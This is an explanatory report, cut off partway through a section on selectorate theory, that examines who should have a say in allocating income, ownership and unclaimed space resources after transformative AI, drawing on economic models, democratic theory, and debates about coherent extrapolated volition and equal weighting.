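# Who should have a say in how resources are allocated after transformative AI

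## What is being allocated, and who might decide

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do nearly all economically valuable work, so that human labour is no longer the main source of income or bargaining power. It does not exist yet, but if someone builds it, machines would produce a great deal of wealth, and some person or group would have to decide who receives that wealth, who controls the machines and who may claim resources that nobody owns today. A constituency is a group whose wishes should count in that decision. Candidates range from the head of a single AI company to everyone alive.

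Writers define transformative AI in slightly different ways, and many use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for much the same thing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) requires unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires machines to do essentially all such tasks more cheaply than people. For the question of income, price is probably the better test. An employer who can rent a machine for less than a worker's wage has little reason to hire even a very good worker.

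### Why income would move from wages to capital

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's scissors or factory equipment. For most of history, production has required both. If a workshop has more hammers than workers, some hammers sit idle, so an extra hammer earns its owner little, while each worker's labour becomes worth more. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use this to explain why capital's share of national income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, however much the rich saved. Once robots can do the work, extra hammers can be used without extra workers, and capital's share can rise towards 100 per cent.

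The economist Thomas Piketty argued that capital was already a good substitute for labour and that inequality therefore tended to grow across generations. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future. Their evidence about the past includes a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Their forecast therefore depends on a break with the historical pattern. They accept that labour's share of income could even rise if machines still can't do some important tasks.

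Growiec and colleagues put the idea into a small model. Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* and cognitive input *S*, and both people (*H*) and AI can supply the cognitive input:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *S*), where *S* = *G*(*H*, *AI*)

Physical capital here includes computer chips and robots. It always needs cognitive input (*S*), since a machine without instructions does nothing. The relationship between people and AI within *S* can vary. While AI is only a tool, human thinking stays scarce and labour keeps its share of income in the long run. The same holds if AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, because people move to the remaining tasks and earn well there, though the owners of AI may do very well in the meantime. With transformative AI, human thinking is no longer essential. Developers can copy the software onto every available chip, so hardware becomes the bottleneck.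 Capital's share of income then tends to 1, while the shares of labour and AI software tend to 0.

The zero for software means that in the long run the money goes to whoever owns the chips and robots, although software's share may rise sharply for a time before hardware runs short.

A shift in income from wages to capital would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. But although each person has only one brain to work with, they can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their heirs. In the model, the spread of capital holdings adds to overall inequality in proportion to the square of capital's share of income. The multiplier is 0.09 when that share is 30 per cent and 1 when it is 100 per cent.

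The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no shares. If capital came to earn all income and everybody's capital were equally productive, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because poorer households keep much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which aren't used to make chips or robots. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

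Workers' share of American income is already falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8 per cent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, and reports that the year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

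How much AI has contributed to this decline is unclear. GDN Online traces the decline over several decades to weaker unions and globalisation, among other forces. Haver Analytics finds that its own measure fell about eight points between 2000 and 2022, from 69 to 61 per cent, and finds no sign in figures up to the first quarter of 2026 that AI has continued the decline. The record lows came after that quarter, but because the decline has so many older causes, it is weak evidence for or against the forecast.

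### Income, ownership and unclaimed resources

The yearly income from AI is the easiest of the stakes to divide. A government can tax it and pay out the revenue, and if parliament sets the payments too low, it can raise them in the next budget.

Ownership of the AI systems and the machines they run on is harder to revisit. It brings a right to future income and often a vote on what a company does, and it compounds. Trammell and Patel point out that the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing companies take money only from large private investors. In the past, accumulated capital corrected this by raising wages, but it would no longer do so if labour stopped being a bottleneck.

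Other resources have no owner yet, and nearly all of them are in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives two reasons to take them seriously, even though natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of global income today. First, a country or company that moved first within the solar system could gain roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow all its rivals without attacking any of them. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and whoever divides them up may do so for a very long time. When people can no longer reverse an early decision, the situation is called lock-in.

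There is little law on this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate space by claims of sovereignty, by use or by occupation, but it leaves unclear whether a company may keep what it digs up. *Statutory Interpretation and Space Resource Governance* describes how the United States, Luxembourg and Japan read the treaty as permitting commercial extraction. The Belfer Center (2025) finds no stable legal foundation for owning such resources. Delegates at the 65th session of the UN subcommittee on space law were still discussing an initial draft of recommended principles, according to the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*.

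The stakes also affect one another. Trammell and Patel observe that machines at sea or in orbit could produce income outside any country's jurisdiction. A government that had counted on taxing that income would be unable to do so.

### A share and a say

A share is a portion of the income or resources, while a say is power over how they are allocated. Suppose a state owns all the AI companies in its territory, and its ruler pays every citizen $1,000 a month from the profits. Each citizen has a share but no vote on its size, so she can do nothing if the ruler cuts it to $600. A trustee who sets a fund's payouts but receives none of them has a say without a share.

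Growiec and colleagues describe a limiting case that separates the two. One country divides all capital equally among its people, while another leaves capital with a few owners but taxes its proceeds at 100 per cent and pays them out equally. Everyone has the same income in both countries, but in the second a small group still owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to hide or move their capital and to lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than profits. They admit this is speculation, but it shows why shares that are equal today might not stay equal if some people have more say than others.

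### How much control comes with the money

Most proposals for spreading the gains from AI are about who gets what share, but each also allocates some control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a short taxonomy from the research institute Epoch AI, arranges these proposals by how much control over capital the recipient gets.

Philanthropy gives recipients the least say. The owners of the robots give away some of their income, perhaps because each wants the others' cooperation and must give to get it. Recipients decide how to spend the money they receive, but not whether they receive any, how much, or for how long. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

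Universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Recipients can spend it as they like, including on shares. As voters, they also choose the politicians who tax and regulate companies in their country, but this gives them no control over a company that moves abroad. They have no vote inside companies unless they buy voting shares. The government might also forbid them from borrowing against future payments.

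With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital. It can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Citizens still act only through the state. They can vote for a government that will run the fund differently, but they cannot sell their part of it or instruct its managers. Some funds, such as Alaska's, pay dividends to residents, while others, such as Norway's, help pay for public services.

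Universal basic capital gives each person income-bearing assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Recipients collect dividends directly rather than through the state, and they can vote at shareholder meetings if the scheme's designers choose to issue voting shares, though one small shareholder cannot decide a vote alone. The designers must also choose whether to let recipients sell. Growiec and colleagues hold that they must not, or the scheme's effect on inequality would collapse. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a blog post on dividing up space, recalls the Russians who received shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people held both the shares and the control that came with them.

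To illustrate the far end of the spectrum, Trammell and Ho describe universal basic capital with "kill switches". Each citizen would own particular equipment and hold a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then switch off their own machines, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike, but could not control anyone else's. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad version would be very dangerous to critical infrastructure.

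Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control does not lie along one line. A democratic fund that uses its large block of shares aggressively may give citizens more influence over companies than millions of scattered holdings would. Placing a sovereign wealth fund in the middle of the spectrum also assumes that the state represents its citizens. Trammell and Ho write that such a fund gives more control to "the citizenry, or at least the state", but in a country without free elections, who has a say depends mostly on which of those two controls the fund.

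Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hand out capital rather than leave people to buy shares with their basic income. People might save too little because they are used to a world in which they could live off their work. Concentrated ownership might give the richest people undue political influence, so one person's shares also protect her neighbours. And the state might manage investments, or install kill switches, more cheaply than individuals could. Behind these reasons is a worry that governments will stop supporting people whose labour they no longer need, although developed countries already support many people who do not work.

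### The candidate constituencies

The question of who has a say over AI arises before any vote on taxes. If developers can make an AI system follow their instructions, someone has to choose those instructions, and someone needs the final say when they are unclear or out of date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says the most obvious arrangement is for the AI project's governing board to have that final say. It adds that if progress were fast and concentrated enough, the board could end up running something close to a world government. If rivals caught up quickly, more familiar institutions would matter more.

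| Constituency | Who belongs to it | How it would exercise its say |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | A chief executive, senior staff and directors | Choose the AI's instructions; decide what the company builds, sells and gives away |
| Shareholders | Owners of voting shares, in proportion to their holdings | Elect and remove directors; vote on major company decisions |
| A national executive | A president or prime minister, with ministers and agencies | Issue orders, licences and contracts; run a state project; vote the state's shares |
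| A national electorate | The eligible voters of one country | Choose lawmakers; vote in referendums on taxes, payments or public ownership |
| A coalition of states | The governments of the member countries | Vote under a treaty, by country or by agreed weights |
| All living people | About eight billion individuals | Vote in a global ballot or choose delegates to a global body |
| Those who cannot vote | Future people, animals and possibly AI systems | Rely on others: trustees, courts, or laws that limit what voters may do |

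The rows overlap. A chief executive may own a lot of stock, and a national executive usually answers to an electorate. The voting rule within a row can matter as much as the choice of row. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat, the organisation that states founded to run a global satellite network, gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. Forethought estimates that one vote per country would give each of about a hundred smaller countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person could instead let a country gain voting power by adding citizens quickly, for instance by counting digital minds as citizens.

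Most beings whose interests matter morally have not been born yet, so neither a coalition of states nor a vote of all living people would include them. Forethought would leave open for now the question of whether AI systems should have rights of their own, arguing that nobody yet knows enough to answer it well.

The franchise is the set of people entitled to a say. It can be narrow, such as a board of nine, or broad, such as a national electorate, although an electorate may hand daily decisions to a very small body.

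A decision-maker is legitimate if people have reason to accept its decisions. People may also accept a government that isn't legitimate, because they fear it or because it pays them well. Capture means making an institution that should serve many people serve a few instead. A minister who steers a public fund's investments to friends has captured the fund. A chief executive can capture a company by colluding with the board, or by ignoring it once the company's AI takes orders from him alone.

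### What the evidence can and cannot show

People can use moral argument to test whether those who support someone's claim to a say would accept the principle behind it in other cases. But people who reason carefully often start from different principles, and those with power may not honour a claim even if it passes this test.

Formal models make the steps between assumptions and conclusions visible. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave markets and preferences loosely specified because they aim to sort policies by their likely direction of effect, not to make numerical predictions. But formal models can't establish whether machines will take over every essential task.

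Past windfalls from oil or privatisation show how real leaders and citizens, with something to lose, behaved when a great deal of money appeared. But those leaders still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and transformative AI might change that. The present conduct of AI companies and governments is closer to the situation this report considers, and outsiders can compare their promises with their actions. These organisations still act under competition and law, though, and do not yet have the power that transformative AI might give them.

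Surveys and experiments can show what people say they want, and sometimes how they divide real money. Answers can shift with the wording of a question, and few respondents have thought much about who should own other galaxies. Popular support for an arrangement is evidence that people accept it, but acceptance is only part of legitimacy.

A detailed scenario must specify who does what and in what order, so readers can find the step that fails, but it doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade, calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction".

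## Moral arguments about who is entitled to a say

Suppose a company in one country sells AI that can do most office work, and forty million people in twenty other countries lose their jobs to it. The profits go to the company's home country, whose government taxes them. Somebody has to decide how much of the money the displaced workers receive, whether the company may keep expanding, and who controls its machines. The company has 5,000 employees and two million shareholders, its home country has 100 million adults, and the twenty other countries have a billion adults between them.

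Philosophers have proposed several principles for choosing who should have a say in a decision like this. Depending on the principle, the group could be a panel of a few dozen people or everyone alive.

### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

A referendum on who gets to vote would first require a decision about who votes in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. If only the home country's adults voted, they would have an incentive to keep the decision for themselves, but if adults in all twenty-one countries voted, the foreigners would outnumber them ten to one. Another referendum to choose between those two electorates would raise the same question, as would every referendum after it.

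Disputes over who should get a vote are common in ordinary politics. Arrhenius discusses the Good Friday Agreement, the Northern Irish peace settlement, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, while only their government represented people in Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary, though both could be sincere democrats. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, although many people drove in from the suburbs.

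In a pioneering 1983 paper on the problem, Frederick Whelan concluded that it reveals "one of the limits of the applicability of democracy". Arrhenius finds this too pessimistic. He separates democracy as a method for making decisions, such as majority voting, from democracy as an ideal, for instance of the fair distribution of power. A method can't pick the group that uses it, because it needs a group first, but an ideal can. If fairness requires that the displaced workers have some power over the company, that is true whether or not anyone has voted on it. People would have to decide who gets a vote by giving reasons before they started counting votes.

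This stops the regress in theory, but in practice some group still has to act first, here the company or its home government. People who already have a vote tend to resist extending it to others. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that each new voter dilutes everyone else's vote. Shortly before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that people who gained the vote would help others to gain it. Instead, middle-class voters wanted to conserve institutions they had once attacked. A promise to start with a narrow franchise and widen it later is therefore less reliable than it sounds.

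One way to soften the problem is to reopen the question regularly. *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray's introduction to a volume of essays, describes Tomer Perry's proposal to make changes to political boundaries more routine and less turbulent. Regular review could work for a yearly tax on the company's profits, but it would do little for people left out of a decision that nobody can reverse, such as a permanent division of space.

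### Everyone whom a decision affects

The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Its premises are that a person's interests matter wherever she lives, and that she can't protect them without some influence over the people who threaten them. Robert Dahl, a political scientist who did much to revive the idea, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw how widely it could apply. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections.

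The principle extends further than Dahl's friend proposed. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that giving a vote only to those a decision actually affects makes no sense. Suppose the home country's parliament must decide whether the company may sell its AI abroad. If parliament refuses, no foreign worker loses a job to the AI, so none of them had a claim to vote on that ground. If parliament agrees, forty million of them should have had a vote, and their votes might have changed the decision. Nobody can know who was entitled to vote until the decision has been made. Goodin therefore extended the principle to everyone a decision might affect. As Fung and Gray summarise his conclusion, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

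In the company's case, the right to vote expands from the home country to the twenty others, and then to people in every country where the company might sell next. The 2012 essay *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* defends the narrower "actually affected" version against Goodin. A defender could use a forecast of who is likely to lose work to decide who votes. But the company, the unions and the twenty governments would all produce different forecasts, and choosing a forecaster would become a fight over who gets to vote.

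A more basic objection is that being affected by a choice often gives a person no right to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it, because whom she marries is her decision. Applying the principle therefore requires already knowing who has which rights. The company's owners would say that they likewise have the right to decide what they sell. The displaced workers would reply that the company is harming them, as a factory harms people downstream when it poisons a river.

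*Defining the demos* argues instead that democracy is about people acting together, and that any group may govern itself as long as it does not harm outsiders. The foreign workers would then have a right not to be harmed instead of a vote. How much that right protects them depends on whether losing a job to a cheaper competitor counts as harm. The law usually treats it as an ordinary risk of trade, partly because the worker can find other work. If machines could do nearly all of the other work too, that reason would disappear, and the workers would have a much better case for compensation or a vote.

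Anna Stilz, another contributor to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, doubts that a vote would protect the workers very well. Minorities may have too few votes to defend themselves, and people in an electorate that spans continents may lack the media and information to use their votes well. She also argues that outsiders' votes can undermine a group that wants to govern itself by its shared values. If a billion foreign adults could vote on the home country's tax law, its own citizens would have very little control over that law.

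Supporters have two ways to make the principle less drastic. One is to give outsiders influence short of a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before a council and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. Under such rules, the company would have to publish its forecast of job losses and hear from unions in the twenty countries, but it could still go ahead.

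The other is to weight votes by what people stand to lose. Angell and Huseby compare several rules for this in *The All Affected Principle*. Under one, a person's vote counts in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests compared with other people's. An accountant who has lost her whole salary would get a heavier vote than a customer who saves a few dollars on his tax return. Under another, which Goodin and Ana Tanasoca devised, everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among many decisions as they like. The accountant could use most of hers on decisions about the company and none on the local bypass. Officials wouldn't have to measure everyone's stakes, but displaced workers would have less voting power left for other decisions that affect them.

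Fung and Gray report Thomas Christiano's argument that in markets, by contrast, the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power over it, because having a lot at stake often means having few alternatives. A restaurant owner can manage for a week without hiring another cook, but a cook who goes a week without work may be unable to pay the rent. A worker whose labour nobody needs at any price has the least bargaining power.

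The principle also applies before there are any profits to divide. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal write of "the affected public" and ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all. If everyone affected is entitled to a say, it is hard to see why they should have one only after the company has built its machines.

### Everyone subject to the deciding authority

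The all-subjected principle gives a smaller electorate. Its premise is that backing orders with force needs a special justification, which a government has only if the people who must obey its laws have a say in them. Fung and Gray trace this idea to Locke and Rousseau. Most democracies come fairly close to the principle, since they give the vote to adult citizens and exclude nearly everyone else.

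In the company example, the home country's 100 million adults would decide how to tax the profits. The displaced workers abroad obey other governments, so they would have no vote in that country. They could vote in their own countries for politicians who would tax the company's local sales or ban its product. This could give them real leverage if the company needs their markets, but it gives them very little if the company can earn its profits without those markets.

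The boundary is less clear than it looks because, as Goodin noted in his 2007 article, a country's laws can bind foreigners who had no part in making them. If the home country made it a crime for anyone in the world to copy the company's software, every foreign programmer would, on a literal reading, be subject to that law and entitled to vote on it.

The stronger objection, at least where AI is concerned, is that a company can change people's lives without giving them orders, as when it displaces workers by making their work worthless. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, set out what they consider the most credible account of being subject to law and find that serious difficulties remain. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. On that view, people who must obey have an especially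 clear claim to a say, but other affected people have a claim too.

### Those who built or paid for the technology

Company leaders and shareholders can appeal to a different idea, that people are entitled to control what they make or pay others to make. The engineers gave years of work, and the investors risked their money. On this view, the two million shareholders in the case would vote according to how many shares they hold, and the 5,000 employees might also have a say. The displaced workers would have no say, and the home country's citizens would have one only through existing laws.

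The argument that a company deserves a say because it built the AI is strongest when the alternative is for outsiders to seize something they did nothing to create. But it proves less than its supporters need. Someone who builds a better loom has a good claim to be paid for it and to choose whom to sell it to, but that doesn't entitle him to decide how every weaver lives once weaving is gone. His contribution might also be smaller than the whole invention, since if a rival would have finished the same system six months later, he only made it available six months sooner. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objects to rewarding founders in particular. The argument also gives the company no claim to the asteroids or the sunlight beyond Earth's orbit until it has done something with them, because nobody built them.

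Sharing AI's gains broadly need not eliminate the builders' reward. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI must become on the tasks it can automate before the American government could fund payments worth 11 per cent of national output. If the government captures about 15 per cent of the income from AI, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If it captures a third, the requirement falls to 3.2 times, and full nationalisation lowers it by a smaller further amount. At 3.2 times, then, the owners could keep two-thirds of the income while the rest funded the payments. Nayebi says that the model does not identify who should receive the payments, and it also does not address who should set them.

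### Those whose data, work and knowledge it draws on

If contributing to AI entitles people to a say, many people besides the developers' employees qualify. Developers train AI models on text, code and pictures that many people made, mostly for other purposes. Those people could argue that the resulting system is a joint product and that the developers made no agreement with them.

Valentini gives a version of the premise in *Who Should Decide*, though for a different case. According to Fung and Gray, the referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union greatly affected her, but she could not vote because she was not a citizen. She concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she had contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. In her view, being affected was not enough by itself, but people who take part in such arrangements should help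 determine changes to them.

Valentini does not extend this to AI, but doing so would distribute the right to a say oddly in the case. A translator in one of the twenty countries, whose published translations helped train the system that replaced her, would have a strong claim. A filing clerk who lost his job on the same day but never posted anything online would have none. A teenager on another continent who posted ten thousand comments about football would have some claim, though nobody could say how large.

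That arbitrariness is a serious problem, and the difficulty of measuring contributions makes it worse. Each person's contribution looks negligible because removing their writing would hardly change the model, but removing everyone's would leave no model. Much of the knowledge also comes from people who died long ago and left no instructions about who should inherit their say. If everyone inherits that say equally, their claim comes from being alive rather than from contributing. According to Fung and Gray, Melissa Lane makes a similar claim about the climate, supposing that each person has a property right to an equal share of the carbon that humanity can safely emit. The same reasoning fits unclaimed resources in space better than it fits a company's software.

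### Those best able to judge

The argument for leaving some decisions about AI to people who understand the subject is that these decisions are very technical, and a wrong answer could hurt everybody, including those who voted for it. Nearly every democracy already accepts a weak form of this idea. Arrhenius observes that voters arguably need some minimum of knowledge and rationality to further their interests, and that states approximate this minimum by setting a voting age.

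For the company, strong expert rule might mean a panel of thirty economists, engineers and specialists in labour law. The panel would probably include nobody who had lost a job to the AI, unless the people choosing its members counted that experience as expertise.

It is hard to say what the experts should be experts on. An engineer can say how soon the next model will replace bookkeepers, and an economist can estimate how much a tax would raise. But neither knows better than a bookkeeper how much of the money she should get, because that question is about values and competing interests. Someone must also decide who is competent to sit on the panel, which repeats the boundary problem of deciding who is entitled to vote. Arrangements that combine experts with other people look more plausible. Valentini discusses a university department hiring a colleague, and remarks that sensible answers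 about who should decide typically include members of the university and possibly outside experts. Similarly, a panel could estimate the effects of each tax rate and let voters choose the rate.

People who run AI projects may say they are the natural experts. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an essay on what values to give AI, warns that systems that simply obey their controllers would realistically lock in rule by a small laboratory elite or a government clique. It grants that some of these people are altruistic, but argues that reaching such positions selects for ambition and power-seeking. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* concedes a similar correlation among autocrats, but argues that the selection must be mostly for competence. One would need to know how a particular person would behave with no rivals left to fear,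 and neither piece offers much evidence about that.

### Those who cannot vote

Every electorate so far has consisted of living adults, but children, future people and animals also have interests at stake. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, notes that proxies could represent them in a democratic process. Current elections have what Arrhenius calls a "presentist bias", because only people who exist now can vote. Later generations, for example, will bear most of the damage from climate change but have no vote on climate policy today. The same bias would affect far more people in a decision to divide up other star systems, since nearly everyone who would ever live there is unborn.

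Under the all-affected principle, these beings have a strong claim, at least to consideration. *Defining the demos* denies that they can have a vote, because only agents can act together and not everything with interests is an agent. But the essay would also forbid voters to injure outsiders, and unborn people could count as outsiders, so its position is less harsh than it sounds. *The Boundary Problem*, a collection of papers, discusses future generations and even the inclusion of AI systems.

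A trustee for future generations would be hard to hold accountable to them. If she traded their claim to resources in space for lower taxes today, they could not vote her out. Firm limits on what living voters may permanently give away would depend less on the trustee's character, but people alive today would still have to write those limits.

### Equal weight as a point of agreement

Whichever of these principles is chosen, some people would rather not follow it. A different argument for including everyone therefore starts from what rivals could agree on when each would prefer to get their own way but a fight might ruin them all.

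The argument grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), on what a very powerful AI should aim for. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that it should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Moore and Gottlieb quote his definition in *Alignment*. It begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and also includes what people would want if they had developed further together and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would predict these improved wishes and act where they agree. Nobody would vote, but someone must still decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

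Yudkowsky proposed that everyone alive should have a say. In a later article he defended this partly as a way to be fair to people who disagree. Someone who cares about animals might want the AI to protect animals from the start. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers have no more reason to listen to her than to a neighbour who doesn't care about them. She would have the same influence as anybody else, and could use it on animals' behalf in something like a parliament. He wanted the programmers to be fair, and not to be "jerks" or start "slap-fights over world domination".

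The question came up again in 2025 on LessWrong, a long-running forum for debate about AI risk, after Gordon Seidoh Worley wrote in favour of "moral alignment". This idea, which he learned from Ronen Bar, is that developers should build AI to be a positive force for all sentient beings, not only humans. Julian Bradshaw agreed that a purely human coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seemed unjust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that this confused morality with game theory. He argued that each person would ideally like the AI to follow their own values alone, and that people include others because they need their cooperation. He added that one can care a great deal about animals without having to bargain with them.

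Habryka argued for equal weights because they are what economists call a focal point, or Schelling point. Two friends who lose each other in a city and can't call may both head for the main railway station, because it stands out and each expects the other to think so. "Each alive human one vote" stands out in the same way among possible divisions of the future. With any other set of weights, people would argue over the details, and meanwhile each party would have a reason to race for the technology instead of negotiating. Habryka thought any reasonable agreement was so much better than a fight that he would not quibble over the exact terms. He added that a simple rule is easier to check. If rivals must inspect the AI's instructions before they trust it, it is harder to hide a favour in a single line that counts everyone equally.

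Another participant doubted that rivals would ever agree to give everyone in the world equal weight, and expected a handful of powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc division in their own favour. The participant knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighting everyone equally, and said that most democracies don't work that way even internally. Habryka answered that direct democracies exist and that one person, one vote is surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves. Another commenter objected that states extended rights to ordinary people largely because their labour was too valuable to waste, a reason that transformative AI would remove.

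Habryka's own premise strengthens the sceptic's point. If people get a place in the bargain because others need their cooperation, a head of government or the staff of a leading AI company should get a much bigger place than a farmer in Malawi. The victors of a world war drafted the United Nations Charter and gave five of their number a permanent veto, which looks more like the sceptic's forecast. Some projects may not need to bargain at all. In an earlier discussion, *What?*, one commenter noted that a small, secret project can also keep its list of beneficiaries small. Another suggested changing the incentives through explicit agreements and surveillance, so that no such project could stay hidden. A contributor to *We're not getting the CEV of humanity even with aligned AI* expects nearly all of an aligned AI's output to serve whoever controls it or has leverage over it, and adds that market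 and regulatory forces may matter more than the developers.

In reply, a commenter in the 2025 exchange kept part of the argument, treating equal weighting as a rallying point for everyone who is not powerful. People who want to stop a takeover can unite behind the obvious demand that everyone count equally. If vegans insist on votes for animals, and others on votes for trees or for their ancestors, the alliance splits and the powerful win by default. This version seems more defensible because the claim is only that opponents of the powerful will find equality easier to demand than anything else, not that the powerful will choose it.

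None of this answers Bradshaw's moral objection. He granted that counting only humans might be the only workable agreement, but still thought it wrong. He imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling members are human, and said an AI that put that quarter first would be acting badly. He would include beings with minds like ours but was unsure about molluscs. Habryka thought the question of animals could wait until people were wiser. Bradshaw answered that by then it might be too late, since those who set up the first system would have fixed whose wishes count, and the excluded would depend on their goodwill. Habryka's advice to wait is sound only if the first system allows new members to be added later.

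Equal weight does not guarantee that everyone does well, either. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that acts on what billions of idealised people want and follows the Condorcet criterion, a voting rule under which an option that beats every other option head-to-head must win. If 51 per cent of people share a first choice that is terrible for the other 49 per cent, that option wins every contest, however much the minority loses. Simple majority voting offers minorities no protection, whereas Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes agree and his parliament in which members can trade would both offer some.

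### What would make a decision legitimate

A decision-maker's legitimacy could rest on a fair procedure or on good results. Whether people accept its decisions is a separate matter. Suppose a company's chief executive gave every displaced worker a generous pension for life. The result would be good and most of the workers might well be content, but they would have had no power to stop him from giving them nothing.

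The likely candidates for deciding the company's case do well on different counts.

| Constituency | Fairness of procedure | Likely results | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Nobody outside the company chose them | They know the technology best, but gain most from keeping the money | Good among shareholders, poor among the displaced |
| Home country's electorate | Fair to its own citizens, but leaves out a billion foreign adults | Probably good at home; voters have little reason to look after foreigners | High at home, low abroad |
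| Coalition of the twenty-one states | Every country has a voice, but some governments may be unelected | Members can trade concessions, or block one another | Probably the highest across all twenty-one |
| All living people | Each person alive counts once | Voters may lack information, and a majority can neglect a minority | Unknown, with no global body to carry out the result |

A decision by all living people ranks highest on procedure, and one by the company's leaders ranks lowest. The ranking on acceptance depends on where people are asked, and a global vote could rank lowest if a powerful country ignored it. Results are the hardest to rank because people disagree about what a good result is. Someone who cares only about total wealth may prefer the company's leaders, who are likely to expand fastest, while someone who cares most about the worst-off would not.

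Some writers think the focus on procedure is a mistake. Stilz points out that churches, universities and companies can govern themselves legitimately without giving every member a vote. Joseph Carens argues, about immigration, that who takes part matters less than what they decide, because human rights limit the acceptable decisions no matter who makes them. By analogy, no electorate of any size would be entitled to let displaced workers starve. Under Arrhenius's distinction between ideals and methods, a person can judge governments purely by their results and still support a broad franchise, because narrow groups tend to favour their own interests and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions in advance.

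How much procedure should count depends partly on whether people can revisit the decision. It may be reasonable to let an electorate chosen for convenience set next year's payments to the displaced workers. But people left out of a permanent grant of resources in space can't rely on later voters to correct it, so they have a much stronger claim to take part in the original decision.

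## Models of small and large ruling coalitions

A good moral claim to a say in how resources are allocated is of little use if the people in power can ignore it. Political scientists and economists have modeled when leaders look after large numbers of people, and in most of their models this depends on whose support a leader needs. AI could let leaders depend on fewer people, because machines could do the work and protect the leader.

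### Why leaders with many supporters provide public goods

Selectorate theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office and, once they are safe, to control as much money as possible. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, an article by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), restates the model. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader and some prospect of becoming one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

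In a democracy with majority rule, the selectorate is most adults and the winning coalition is just over half of them. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contrasts this with monarchies, where only a few nobles have a say, and with autocracies, which have a large selectorate but a small winning coalition. In an autocracy, millions of people may belong to the ruling party, while a few hundred generals and officials keep the ruler in office.

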